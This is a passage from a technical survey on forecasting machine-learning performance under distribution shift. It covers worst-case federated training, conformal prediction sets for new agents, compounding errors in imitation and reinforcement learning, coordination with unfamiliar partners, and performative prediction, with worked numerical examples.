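| 1,355 | 2 points |
| 5,420 | 1 point |

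Showing that a forecast is wrong can take fewer cases. If a team predicted an error rate of 8% and the true rate is 17%, about 106 cases give a 90% chance of detecting that the rate is higher than predicted, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the true rate is 11%, the same chance of detecting this, at the same risk, requires about 800 cases.

Even a very small labelled sample can estimate performance about as accurately as the label-free methods. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) reports root-mean-square errors on CIFAR-100 of 9.8 points with 20 labelled cases, 5.5 with 60 and 5.0 with 80, apparently for random sampling. By the usual formula for sampling error, matching FRAP's average error of 6.5 points takes about 24 random labels if the model's error rate is 20%, and about 37 if it is 50%. Random labels also give a known margin of error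 that shrinks as more are added, whereas adding unlabelled cases cannot correct a false assumption in a label-free method.

The cases must come from enough agents. If the intraclass correlation is 0.05 and each agent supplies ten cases, a margin of 5 points requires about 315 cases from 32 agents, compared with 217 if the cases were independent. Five agents cannot reach that margin with any number of cases, because their effective sample size cannot exceed 100, which gives a margin of 7.4 points at best.

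For the medical test, the sample must include patients with negative results, because the missed cases are among them. At the site where sensitivity fell to 57.5%, fully diagnosing 100 random patients would find about ten who are sick. A test with 95% sensitivity would miss three or more of those ten about 1% of the time, compared with 87% for a test with 57.5% sensitivity.

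## Worst-case training and prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A team can label cases from a new site only after it knows which site that is. If it needs a guarantee before then, it can try to find one that holds for a range of sites. It can train the model for the least favourable mixture of the participating agents' data, or it can keep the existing model and have it output a set of labels large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability.

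### Training for the worst mixture

Standard federated training weights each agent by its number of records, so the model suits a population with the same proportions. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) assumes only that the deployment distribution is a mixture of the participating agents' distributions, in any proportions.

Nobody knows the weights λₖ of this mixture, so Mohri and colleagues look for the model w with the lowest loss under the worst weights:

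minimise over w the maximum over λ of Σₖ λₖLₖ(w).

Here Lₖ(w) is the model's average loss on agent k's training records, and the weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so if the team allows all such weights, the maximum is the loss of the worst-served agent.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. The model's parameters move a small step in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.
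2. Each weight λₖ rises in proportion to agent k's current loss. The server then replaces the weights with the nearest ones that are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Agents with high losses therefore gain weight, and the others lose it. The final model is the average of the models from all T rounds. For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss approaches the best possible at a rate of 1/√T.

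Their proof that this can change the result uses two agents with equal amounts of data and a single possible input. The first agent's labels are always 1, and the second's are 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The model can only choose a probability for label 1, and its loss is the negative logarithm described earlier:

| | Ordinary training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 1 | 75% | 50% |
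| Loss for the first agent | 0.288 | 0.693 |
| Loss for the second agent | 0.837 | 0.693 |
| Average loss | 0.562 | 0.693 |

The two agents start with equal weights. The second agent has the higher loss, so its weight rises until the first agent's weight is zero. The worst-case loss falls by 0.144 and the average loss rises by 0.131. The team can now forecast a loss of 0.693 for any mixture of the two agents, but only because the model gives each of the two labels a probability of 1/2 on every example.

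How much overall accuracy worst-case training loses depends on how common the worst-served group is. Mohri and colleagues predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, treating the 413 people with a doctorate as one domain and the other 32,148 as another. Worst-case training raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered overall accuracy from 82.1% to 80.1%. In a population like the training data, 127 of every 10,000 people have a doctorate. The model trained for the worst case would make about 2 fewer mistakes on them and about 200 more on everyone else. Worst-case training is sensible here only if the model may be used in a population where many more people have doctorates.

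Worst-case training doesn't always lower overall accuracy. On photographs of three types of clothing, it raised accuracy on shirts, the hardest type, from 71.2% to 74.5%, and overall accuracy did not fall.

### The bound and its limits

For the error rate, the bound of Mohri and colleagues has the form

error on a mixture ≤ training error on the same mixture + complexity term + ε + √(s ln(N/δ)/(2m)).

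It holds with probability 1 − δ for all allowed mixtures at once. The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the total number of training records, and mₖ is agent k's share of them.
- s = m Σₖ λₖ²/mₖ is the skewness, which measures how far the mixture departs from the proportions in the training data. It equals 1 if the proportions are the same.
- N is the number of mixtures needed for every allowed mixture to be within a distance ε of one of them.

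The complexity term depends on how varied the available models are. The last term behaves as if the team had m/s records. If all the weight falls on one agent, m/s is that agent's own number of records. In the census example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the last term is 1.1 points for the original proportions and 9.6 points for a population of only people with doctorates.

With many small agents, the worst case would depend on a handful of records. Mohri and colleagues therefore recommend using clusters of agents as domains when there are very many agents. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Ro, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts the approach to federations with that many agents.

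These guarantees hold only for mixtures of the participating agents. Suppose that the second agent's labels in the example were equal to 1 in 80% of cases. Worst-case training would then assign label 1 a probability of 80%, and the loss would be at most 0.50 for every mixture of the two agents. A new agent whose labels are always 0 is not such a mixture, and its loss would be 1.61.

Mohri and colleagues extend the bound to other targets by adding the ℓ₁ distance from the target to the nearest mixture, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If 10% of deployment cases are of a kind that no participating agent has, this distance adds 20 points. If all of them are, it adds 200 points and the bound is vacuous. As with the domain adaptation bound, a team can't measure the distance until it has data from the target.

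### Methods aimed at unseen agents

Wu and colleagues use a loss that gives rare records more weight, and they also weight each agent by the variety of its labels. Each agent computes the entropy H of its label frequencies, using natural logarithms, and sends this number to the server. The server weights the agent's updates in proportion to e^H, which is 1 for an agent with a single label and 10 for an agent with ten equally common labels.

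In the experiments, 40 of 100 simulated agents took part in training, and the test data matched the label frequencies of all 100. On handwritten digits, accuracy averaged 74.9% with entropy weights, 70.7% with equal weights and 53.1% with weights based on the number of records. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 35.7%, 34.9% and 33.2%. The digit results had standard deviations of 10 to 13 points, so the advantage of entropy weights over equal weights could be due to chance. The test data also represented the 40 participating agents, so the scores do not measure accuracy on unseen agents alone.

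Wu and colleagues also tried selecting, in each round, the agents whose gradients differed most from the others'. On digits this gave about 82%, compared with 69.4% for random selection. But using all 40 agents in every round gave 80.1%, so most of the improvement only recovered what random selection had lost.

Worst-case training can concentrate on an outlier that resembles no future agent. In *Beyond the Federation*, Ma, Li and Peng (2024) try to avoid this with topology-aware federated learning. The server links agents whose models have similar parameters, assuming that their data are similar too. It then gives a higher prior weight to agents that lie more often on the shortest paths between other agents. Training minimises the worst-case loss over mixtures that stay close to these prior weights. With equal prior weights, the method reduces to ordinary training if no departure from them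 is allowed, and to worst-case training if departures are unlimited.

They tested the models on image styles, hospitals and institutions that had no part in training:

| Task | Ordinary federated training | Worst-case training | Topology-aware training | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in a new image style (accuracy) | 67.4% | 68.4% | 70.0% | 81.4–83.6% |
| Predicting deaths in hospitals of a new region (ranking score) | 57.2% | 57.2% | 58.4% | 67.0% |
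| Marking brain tumours at new institutions (overlap score) | 71.5% | 72.1% | 74.3% | 83.1% |

The ranking score is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a patient who died than for one who survived, so 50% is no better than chance. The comparison for image styles is less direct because its pooled figures come from methods designed for new styles.

Ma and colleagues' method gained 1 to 3 points over ordinary training, while pooling the data would have gained about 10 or more. The mixtures contain only participating agents, so the method has no guarantee for unseen ones. In another test, models trained on temperatures in the 24 northern US states predicted those in the 24 southern states. Topology-aware training reduced the mean squared error in the southern states from 2.02 to 1.74, but the error in the northern states was only 0.14, so a team that expected the northern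 error everywhere would have underestimated the southern one by a factor of 12.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction reverses the forecasting problem. The team chooses the error rate, and the size of the answer adjusts to it. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train a model and keep n labelled records out of training for calibration.
2. Give each calibration record a score for how poorly its true label fits the model's prediction. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label.
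3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as a threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration records and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 25%. For a patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 30% for bronchitis and 10% for neither, the set would contain pneumonia and bronchitis.

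The prediction set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, a property called coverage. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration records and the new record would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that exchangeable records need not be independent. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any position among all n + 1 scores. In the example, it has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 lowest. This reasoning does not depend on the model, so the guarantee holds for any model, including a bad one.

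The probability is an average over many possible calibration sets. For independent records, the coverage of any one threshold varies around the target. At a target of 90%, the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points with 50 calibration records and about 0.9 with 1,000.

### Calibrating across agents

An agent with few records could get a steadier threshold by using other agents' scores. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes a method by Lu and colleagues (2023) in which each agent computes its scores locally. The server estimates the quantile of all the scores from compressed summaries, then sends the threshold back to the agents. The method replaces exchangeability with partial exchangeability, which means that the new record belongs to one of the participating agents and is exchangeable with that agent's records.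 *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models* (2025) reports that this guarantees coverage for a known mixture of the agents.

A different mixture can have lower coverage. If eight of ten equally large agents have 97% coverage and the other two have 62%, the average is 90%, but a deployment that serves only the last two gets 62%. The equivalent of worst-case training would be to compute a threshold for each agent and use the highest. This would ensure the target coverage for every mixture of the agents, but most of them would get larger prediction sets.

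*Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) compared several methods with 11 agents and a coverage target of 90%. Calibrating only on local data made coverage and set size vary widely. Two methods that combined quantiles from different agents missed the target because they did not correct for the differences between agents.

Such a correction is possible under label shift, which *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023), by Plassier and colleagues, studies. The usual correction applies the label weights described earlier to the calibration scores. Suppose a threshold covers 98% of healthy patients and 82% of sick ones. Coverage is 90% at a hospital where half of the patients are sick, but 83.6% at a clinic where 90% are sick. Weights of 1.8 for sick patients and 0.2 for healthy ones raise the threshold enough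 to bring the clinic's coverage to 90%. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity*, Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2023) allow for more general differences between agents and construct separate sets for each one.

### Coverage for a new agent

None of these federated methods gives any guarantee for an agent outside the federation. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) treats predicting a new record for a new subject and for a known subject as separate problems. Records from the same agent resemble each other, so a new agent's record is not exchangeable with the pooled records of the others.

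Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, assume hierarchical exchangeability, which means that reordering the agents, or the records within an agent, doesn't change the joint distribution. They train the model on some agents and calibrate it on K₁ others. Each calibration agent gets a total weight of 1/(K₁ + 1), split equally among its scores. The remaining 1/(K₁ + 1) stands for the new agent, whose unknown scores the method treats as infinite. The threshold is the lowest value with at least 1 − α of the weight at or below it.

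A finite threshold therefore requires 1/(K₁ + 1) to be at most α. This means at least 9 calibration agents for 90% coverage, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%, however many scores each agent has. The new agent is as likely as any other to be the strangest of the group. With 18 calibration agents, that chance is 1 in 19, or 5.3%, which is too high for 95% coverage because the data don't limit how strange the new agent could be.

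| Calibration agents | Share of their scores below the threshold, for 95% coverage | Upper limit on actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | No finite threshold | 100% |
| 19 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 100% |
| 50 | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 95.95% | 97.0% |
| 500 | 95.2% | 95.4% |

The upper limit comes from a second part of the theorem by Lee and colleagues, which assumes that no two scores are equal. With 20 hospitals, the threshold can exclude at most 0.25% of the scores, which corresponds to 5% of one hospital's scores. A single unusual hospital can therefore make the sets large for everyone. With six hospitals, the guaranteed coverage could be at most 6/7, or 85.7%, and only if none of them had helped train the model.

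A new agent often has a few labelled records before it needs predictions. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses half of them to adapt the prediction to the new agent and the other half to provide some of its missing calibration scores. To weight these scores, the method selects another agent at random, assigns the new agent the same number of records as the selected agent, and removes the selected agent from calibration.

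How much this helps depends on how many records the agents have. Suppose a new hospital has 10 labelled records and the others have 100 each. After the first five records, 95 places remain for calibration scores and 90 of them are still empty, so a 95% guarantee still needs 19 other hospitals. If the others had only 12 records each, just two of seven places would be empty and six hospitals would be enough. When agents have many records, the benefit comes mostly from adapting the prediction.

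The method also assumes that the number of records an agent holds is unrelated to its distribution. This assumption would fail if, for example, large hospitals received more difficult cases.

### What coverage leaves open

A prediction set that contains every label has perfect coverage but gives the user no information. If a model guesses at random among ten equally common classes, 90% coverage requires sets of about nine labels. *FedCF* (2025) notes that higher coverage usually requires larger sets, so a report of coverage should also give the average set size.

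Coverage for a new agent is an average over agents, so a 95% target allows full coverage for 95% of agents and none for the other 5%. It is also an average over inputs. Lee and colleagues recount earlier proofs that, if inputs vary continuously and the answer is a number, no method that gives intervals of finite width can guarantee coverage for every input and every distribution.

Some weaker guarantees are possible. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) aims for coverage within groups that the team defines in advance, such as age groups that cut across hospitals. The groups may overlap, and the agents send only compact summaries of their scores. The 2025 paper on generative models instead approximates coverage for individual inputs, so its guarantee depends on how good the approximation is.

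Conformal methods for shifted data also need assumptions about the shift. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that many versions of the method take partial information about the data as given and assume a distribution for the rest. The standard version takes the records as given, but not their order, and assumes that every order is equally likely. Under a known covariate or label shift, weights make some orders more likely than others, and the guarantee depends on having the right weights.

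The scanner example shows what can happen without them. Suppose the model with the scanner shortcut gives probabilities that match the frequencies at both the hospital and the screening centre, and the team calibrates it for 90% coverage on held-back patients from both. The threshold is then 0.20, and the sets contain the right label for 91% of these patients. At the new hospital with the screening centre's type of scanner, where half of the patients are sick, every set contains only the label "healthy", so coverage is 50%. With a target of 95%, patients with signs of disease would get both labels, and coverage at the new hospital would be 97.5%. The team cannot tell from the calibration data that the sets would miss the 90% target at the new hospital but meet the 95% target.

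## When agents act on what they have learned

A handwriting recogniser that misreads one letter still receives the same next letter. But when a robot takes a wrong turn, its next input comes from somewhere the right route would never have led. If a team validates such an agent on recorded data, they measure its error rate on inputs it may not encounter in deployment.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trying actions and observing the rewards. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as a delivery or a game, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. The state of the environment is everything that affects what happens next. Under partial observation, the agent's input doesn't show the whole state. A robot with a forward-facing camera, for example, has to remember what is behind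 it.

### Errors that change the next input

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert from records of situations and the expert's actions in them. Its error rate is how often its choice differs from the expert's on records held back from training. If that rate is 0.001 and an episode has 100 steps, the obvious forecast is 0.1 mistakes per episode.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a much weaker guarantee. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the agent has an average error rate of ε over the T steps of the expert's episodes, then

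expected cost of the agent ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

With these numbers, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. After its first mistake, the agent may be in a situation the expert never met, and it could then be wrong at every remaining step. The worst case occurs when all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of a mistake there, and that mistake can spoil all 100 steps. If the chance is instead 0.001 at every step, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 4.9, still 49 times the obvious forecast of 0.1.

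Many tasks allow an agent to recover from mistakes, so the actual cost can be much lower. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger, a training method that makes use of this. The agent acts, the expert labels the situations the agent reached, and the team adds these labels to the data and retrains the agent. Suppose the agent's error rate is 0.001 in the situations it reaches, and a mistake never adds more than 5 to the total cost. Over 100 steps, the extra cost is then about 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5. Adding more of the expert's own records would not guarantee this, because they contain few or no examples of recovering from the agent's mistakes.

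### An agent that cannot tell which environment it is in

Practice in the environment itself gives an agent experience of its own mistakes, but usually in only a few environments. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, it has learned to read every map perfectly. Suppose that it reads 80% of new maps correctly:

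| Strategy | Success in training zoos | Success in new zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Read the map | 100% | 80% |
| Look through the windows | 95% | 95% |

Training selects the map because it works best in every training zoo, and the team forecasts a success rate of 100%. The new zoos come from the same distribution as the training zoos, so distribution shift does not explain the 20-point difference.

The map shows exactly where the otters are, so in principle the robot observes everything it needs. But it can't reliably read a new map, so in practice the location is partly hidden. Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP, where POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process and "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. The construction has three steps:

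1. Give every possible environment M a prior probability.
2. Update these probabilities with the training data D, which gives the posterior distribution P(M|D).
3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from P(M|D) and keep it until the episode ends. The agent sees the current state but not which environment it is in.

If the true environment is a draw from the prior, then

expected return in deployment = average return over environments drawn from P(M|D).

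In theory, this gives the correct forecast from training data alone, but nobody can list all the environments a camera might show or say how probable each one is.

The construction also shows why the best policy in training can be a poor choice for deployment. In a second example, an agent has to name the item in a photograph and keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose that, for a new photograph, the posterior gives three labels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and that the episode ends after 20 wrong guesses:

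| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | 8 |
| Guess at random each time, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 60%, 30% and 10% | 1.7 |
| Try the labels in order of probability, without repeats | 0.5 |

The second policy is the best for an agent without memory. If the agent knows the labels of all its training photographs, it can label them perfectly without changing its guess, so it has no reason to learn the third policy during training. Testing only the first guess would not reveal the problem, because the first and third policies are both right 60% of the time on that guess. When Ghosh and colleagues ran this task with photographs of clothing, a standard algorithm learned to repeat its guess and did worse on new photographs than versions that changed their guess after a mistake.

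The right amount of randomness in a policy depends on what the agent is unsure about, so adding randomness to every policy is not a general remedy. Ghosh and colleagues instead trained four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalized each for departing from a combined policy. They tested this method, LEEP, on four video games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, it scored higher than PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in three games and about the same in the fourth. When PPO trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, its score on new levels fell and ended below that of its random starting policy.

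### What a policy remembers about its training levels

An agent that recognises a training level can replay the moves that worked there. It may recognise the level by its background or by its layout, for example if only one level has two enemies before the first platform. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran et al., 2020) shows that this is hard to prevent when the agent observes only part of the state, because the memory of past observations it needs to work out the current state also helps it identify the level.

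They also derive a bound based on the number of training levels, N. If expected returns lie between −C/2 and C/2, then

average difference between the returns on training levels and on all levels ≤ √(2C²I/N),

where I is the information that the policy contains about the set of training levels. For C = 1, the bound is vacuous once the policy contains half a nat per level.

In CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin, Bertran and colleagues obtained these scores:

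| Training | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 levels, standard method | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| 500 levels, their ensemble method | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The standard method reached the coin on about 97% of training levels but only 75% of new ones. The agent trained on unlimited levels did worse in training but much better on new levels, so the agent with the highest training score had the lowest score on new levels. The gap between the standard method's two scores is 23% of the range of possible scores. The bound allows a gap that large only if the policy contains at least 13 nats of information about the 500 training levels, or 0.026 nats per level.

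In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) measured what agents remember about their levels by training a simple classifier to identify, from an agent's internal features, which of 200 levels it was playing. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Across 16 games and several training methods, the amount of information the features held about the level had a correlation of 0.6 with the gap in performance between training levels and new ones.

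This diagnostic is useful for an agent with few environments because it doesn't require any held-out levels. However, it can't be used as the I in the bound, because the identity of one of 200 levels contains at most ln 200, or 5.3 nats, and a policy can contain far more information about the whole training set. Less information is also not always better. The training method that reduced it most had the smallest gap but the worst scores on new levels, because the agents also learned less.

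Some training methods choose difficult levels more often or generate new ones, which adds a second source of error. Garcin and colleagues separate the two with these measures:

- **GenGap** is the average return on the original training levels minus the average return on held-out levels.
- **ShiftGap** is the average return on the mix of levels used in training minus the average return on the original training levels, all weighted equally.

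Suppose an agent averages 9.0 on the mix, 7.5 on the original levels and 7.0 on held-out ones. The ShiftGap is 1.5 and the GenGap is 0.5, so three-quarters of the drop comes from training on the wrong mix. The ShiftGap differs from the shift gap defined at the start, which concerns deployment conditions.

In the game Miner, Garcin and colleagues added training levels and favoured those where the agent predicted its return badly. The GenGap shrank only because scores on the original levels fell; scores on new levels did not improve. Their own method generates levels using a model fitted to the original ones, which keeps the mix of levels close to the target. In a grid navigation task, this method achieved 1.2 times the return of the next best method on held-out levels.

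### Partners from the same training run

An agent's environment includes other agents, and agents that train together can come to depend on each other's habits. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. After 100,000 training episodes, the agents covered all three landmarks in 48% of test episodes.

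In the successful episodes, the agents had clear preferences. Agent 3, for example, went to landmark 3 in 99% of them. Matiisen and colleagues then paired each trained agent with two simple partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. The table shows how often all three landmarks were covered in one training run:

| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
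|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

The average is 33%, but the results range from 2% to 78%. When an agent's favourite landmark was free, the team did better than it had with the agent's training partners, because the simple partners never competed for that landmark. When the agent's least favourite was free, the team nearly always failed, even though the agent could see the landmarks and the other agents. The other training runs showed a similar pattern.

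None of the agents could have discovered this from its own records, which all came from episodes with the same two partners. Shuffling the agents' order in each episode, so that an agent could not assume which partner was which, made success rates similar with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Training several versions of each agent improved the results with trained partners but did not close the gap.

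Later tests found even larger gaps in other tasks. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Agents scored about 24 with partners from their own training run, but only about 2.5 with partners from other runs of the same algorithm, because each run had developed its own conventions for giving hints. The researchers then randomly relabelled the card colours during training so that a convention could not depend on a particular colour. This raised the score with partners from other runs to about 15.

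Training on a wider range of tasks may also help. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents with a single partner across a very large number of generated tasks. These agents cooperated better with new partners, including people, than agents trained with competing methods did.

### Predictions that change the population

Even a model that takes no actions can affect what happens after its release if people respond to its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) names this effect and treats the deployment distribution as a function D(θ) of the model's parameters θ. Validation data are collected while people are responding to the previous model, so their distribution differs from the one the new model will face.

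For example, a navigation app predicts the delay on a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge if the prediction is high. Suppose that a prediction of θ minutes leads to an average delay of 30 − 0.5θ minutes. Without any predictions, the delay is 30 minutes, so this is what the first model predicts. The team then retrains after each release:

| Release | Predicted delay | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|
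| 1 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 3 | 22.5 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| 4 | 18.8 minutes | 20.6 minutes |

The predictions approach 20 minutes, at which point they come true. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

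ε < γ/β.

The symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the population, the largest Wasserstein distance that the distribution moves per unit of change in the parameters.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. It must be greater than zero, so that the loss has a single, well-defined minimum.
- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data and the parameters.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bridge example with squared error, γ = β and ε = 0.5, so the distance halves each time. If drivers reacted more strongly and the delay were 44 − 1.2θ, a prediction of 20 would still come true, but a first prediction of 30 would be followed by 8, 34.4 and 2.7, and the errors would keep growing. Neural network losses generally lack the required curvature, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining them will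 converge.

A stable model is not always the best one. If a lender charges high interest to people it expects to default, the high payments can cause some of the defaults. The model's forecasts may then be accurate, but a model that led to lower rates might result in fewer defaults.

When several agents learn at once, they can keep each other's predictions from settling. Suppose a second app attracts as many drivers as the first, and the delay becomes 40 − 0.5(θ₁ + θ₂). If both apps start at 30 and retrain at the same time, their predictions alternate between 10 and 30 indefinitely. Either app's predictions would settle if the other's stayed fixed. With three such apps and a delay of 50 − 0.5(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃), the swings grow. If the apps instead split the original drivers, the total response would be the same as for one app, and the predictions would settle.

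*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) derives conditions under which several learners reach a joint equilibrium. The cause of the swings would be hard to identify from one app's data alone, which show that the delays change after each release but not how much of the change comes from the other app's predictions.

In a federation, all agents use the same model, but their populations may respond to it differently. *Performative Federated Learning* (2023) proves that a version of federated averaging can still converge to a stable model. In a version of the bridge example with ten equally weighted agents, whether the shared prediction settles depends on the average sensitivity. If nine populations have a sensitivity of 0.2 and one has a sensitivity of 3, all in the same direction, the average is 0.48 and the prediction settles, though it may still be far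 off for the agent with the most reactive population.

### Measuring the effect of a shift

Covariate, label and concept shift describe changes in inputs and labels, but an acting agent can also have a faulty motor or a new starting position. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changes in five components:

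- the state in which an episode starts
- the way sensors turn a state into an observation
- the way software and hardware turn the learned policy into a choice of action
- the way the environment responds to an action
- the way it gives rewards

Each can change between training and deployment, while the agent is operating, or both. Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to the others. In published results for a simulated running robot trained with PPO, random noise in the observations cut the return from 5,751 to 901, a loss of 84%. Noise with the same standard deviation in the actions cut it to 3,790, a loss of 34%. Wibowo and colleagues caution that equal standard deviations do not make the two changes equally severe.

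The best method can also depend on the change. For simulated robot hands, they compared success rates under altered conditions with those at the end of training:

| Method | Loss after a large change of colours | Loss after a large change of camera view |
|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 30% | 81% |
| SGQN | 64% | 43% |

The losses are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published graphs. But the differences are so large that a team testing only new colours could easily choose the wrong method for a robot whose camera might move.

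They also changed the conditions while agents were still learning in a simple grid world. When the obstacles began to move, an algorithm called DQN recovered almost completely, but this change harmed PPO more than any other. Wibowo and colleagues combine several measures of performance and recovery into a single score and report the immediate drop separately. The drop matters for a forecast because a robot may do damage before it adapts.

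Some shifts do not change the distribution of observations. Suppose a robot starts on the left in 70% of episodes, and its camera shows the correct side. After a change, it starts on the left in 30% of episodes, but the camera image is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" at the start of 70% of episodes, so an alarm that monitors the starting images would not go off. The change can become visible once the robot moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

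An agent's average return over time can hide a decline. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of three agents with the same average return, one of which starts highest and ends lowest as conditions worsen. The paper recommends tracking the return from episode to episode. A team that controls when a distribution shift happens can run the same agent with and without the shift and compare the changes in return. If the return falls from 100 to 60 with the shift and from 100 to 95 without it, the shift accounts for a loss of 35.

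In a deterministic simulator with fixed random seeds, the second run shows exactly what would have happened without the shift. Teams can test an agent with new partners the same way, by replacing its partners midway through. When a team does not control the timing, Fujimoto and colleagues suggest extrapolating the trend in returns with 99% prediction intervals, though this assumes that the trend will continue.

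Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, tested agents that add or remove copies of a simulated web service as demand changes. The agents trained on one pattern of demand and then handled five others without retraining. The table gives the average number of violations, in which the service was too slow or made too many errors, for PPO and for a fixed rule that aims to keep processor use at 70%:

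| Demand | PPO | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation (used in training) | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Regular cycle | 0 | 0 |
| Steady increase | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular bursts | 13.7 | 30.0 |
| One sudden spike | 19.1 | 15.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO transfers to the three easier patterns but not to bursts and spikes. However, PPO already had 12.6 violations on its training pattern, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five training runs. The 13.7 violations under bursts are therefore not evidence that the shift made PPO worse, and the spike results vary too much to show that it did, with a standard deviation of 17.8. The training score was still a poor forecast, since the number of violations ranged from 0 to 19.1 depending on the pattern.

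The fixed rule was cheaper than PPO on all six patterns. It also had fewer violations during the spike than any of the six learning algorithms, although the paper's summary states that the best of them did better there. The units are also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues define a violation as a single step and use episodes of 240 steps, yet report up to 989 violations for one algorithm.

### What low regret under many shifts requires

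Testing an agent under every possible change to its environment is impossible, so it would help to know what an agent must have learned to cope with all of them. Richens and Everitt (2024) give a partial answer in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. An agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best achievable. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to predict what happens when something changes one of them. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has low regret under a wide enough range of changes, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its reward. If its regret is zero, the reconstruction is exact.

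The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose action B normally earns x more than action A, where x is unknown. With probability q, a shift replaces the normal conditions with conditions in which A earns 1 more than B. The two actions are equally good when q = (1 − q)x. If an agent with zero regret switches from B to A at q = 0.2, then x must be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Repeating this for many shifts reveals the probabilities that connect the variables. An agent with some regret may switch a little too early or late, which makes the reconstructed values less precise.

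A model that relies on the scanner shortcut described earlier would fail under some of these shifts. A model can do well regardless of how hospitals assign their scanners only if it distinguishes the disease's effect on the image from patterns created by how the hospital assigns scanners.

The theorem has several limits:

- The range of shifts is very wide and includes random mixtures of changes to each relevant variable. Success at three new hospitals does not imply that a model has learned the causes.
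- The agent knows which shift has occurred and can adjust its policy to it. A deployed agent often has to find this out from its own observations.
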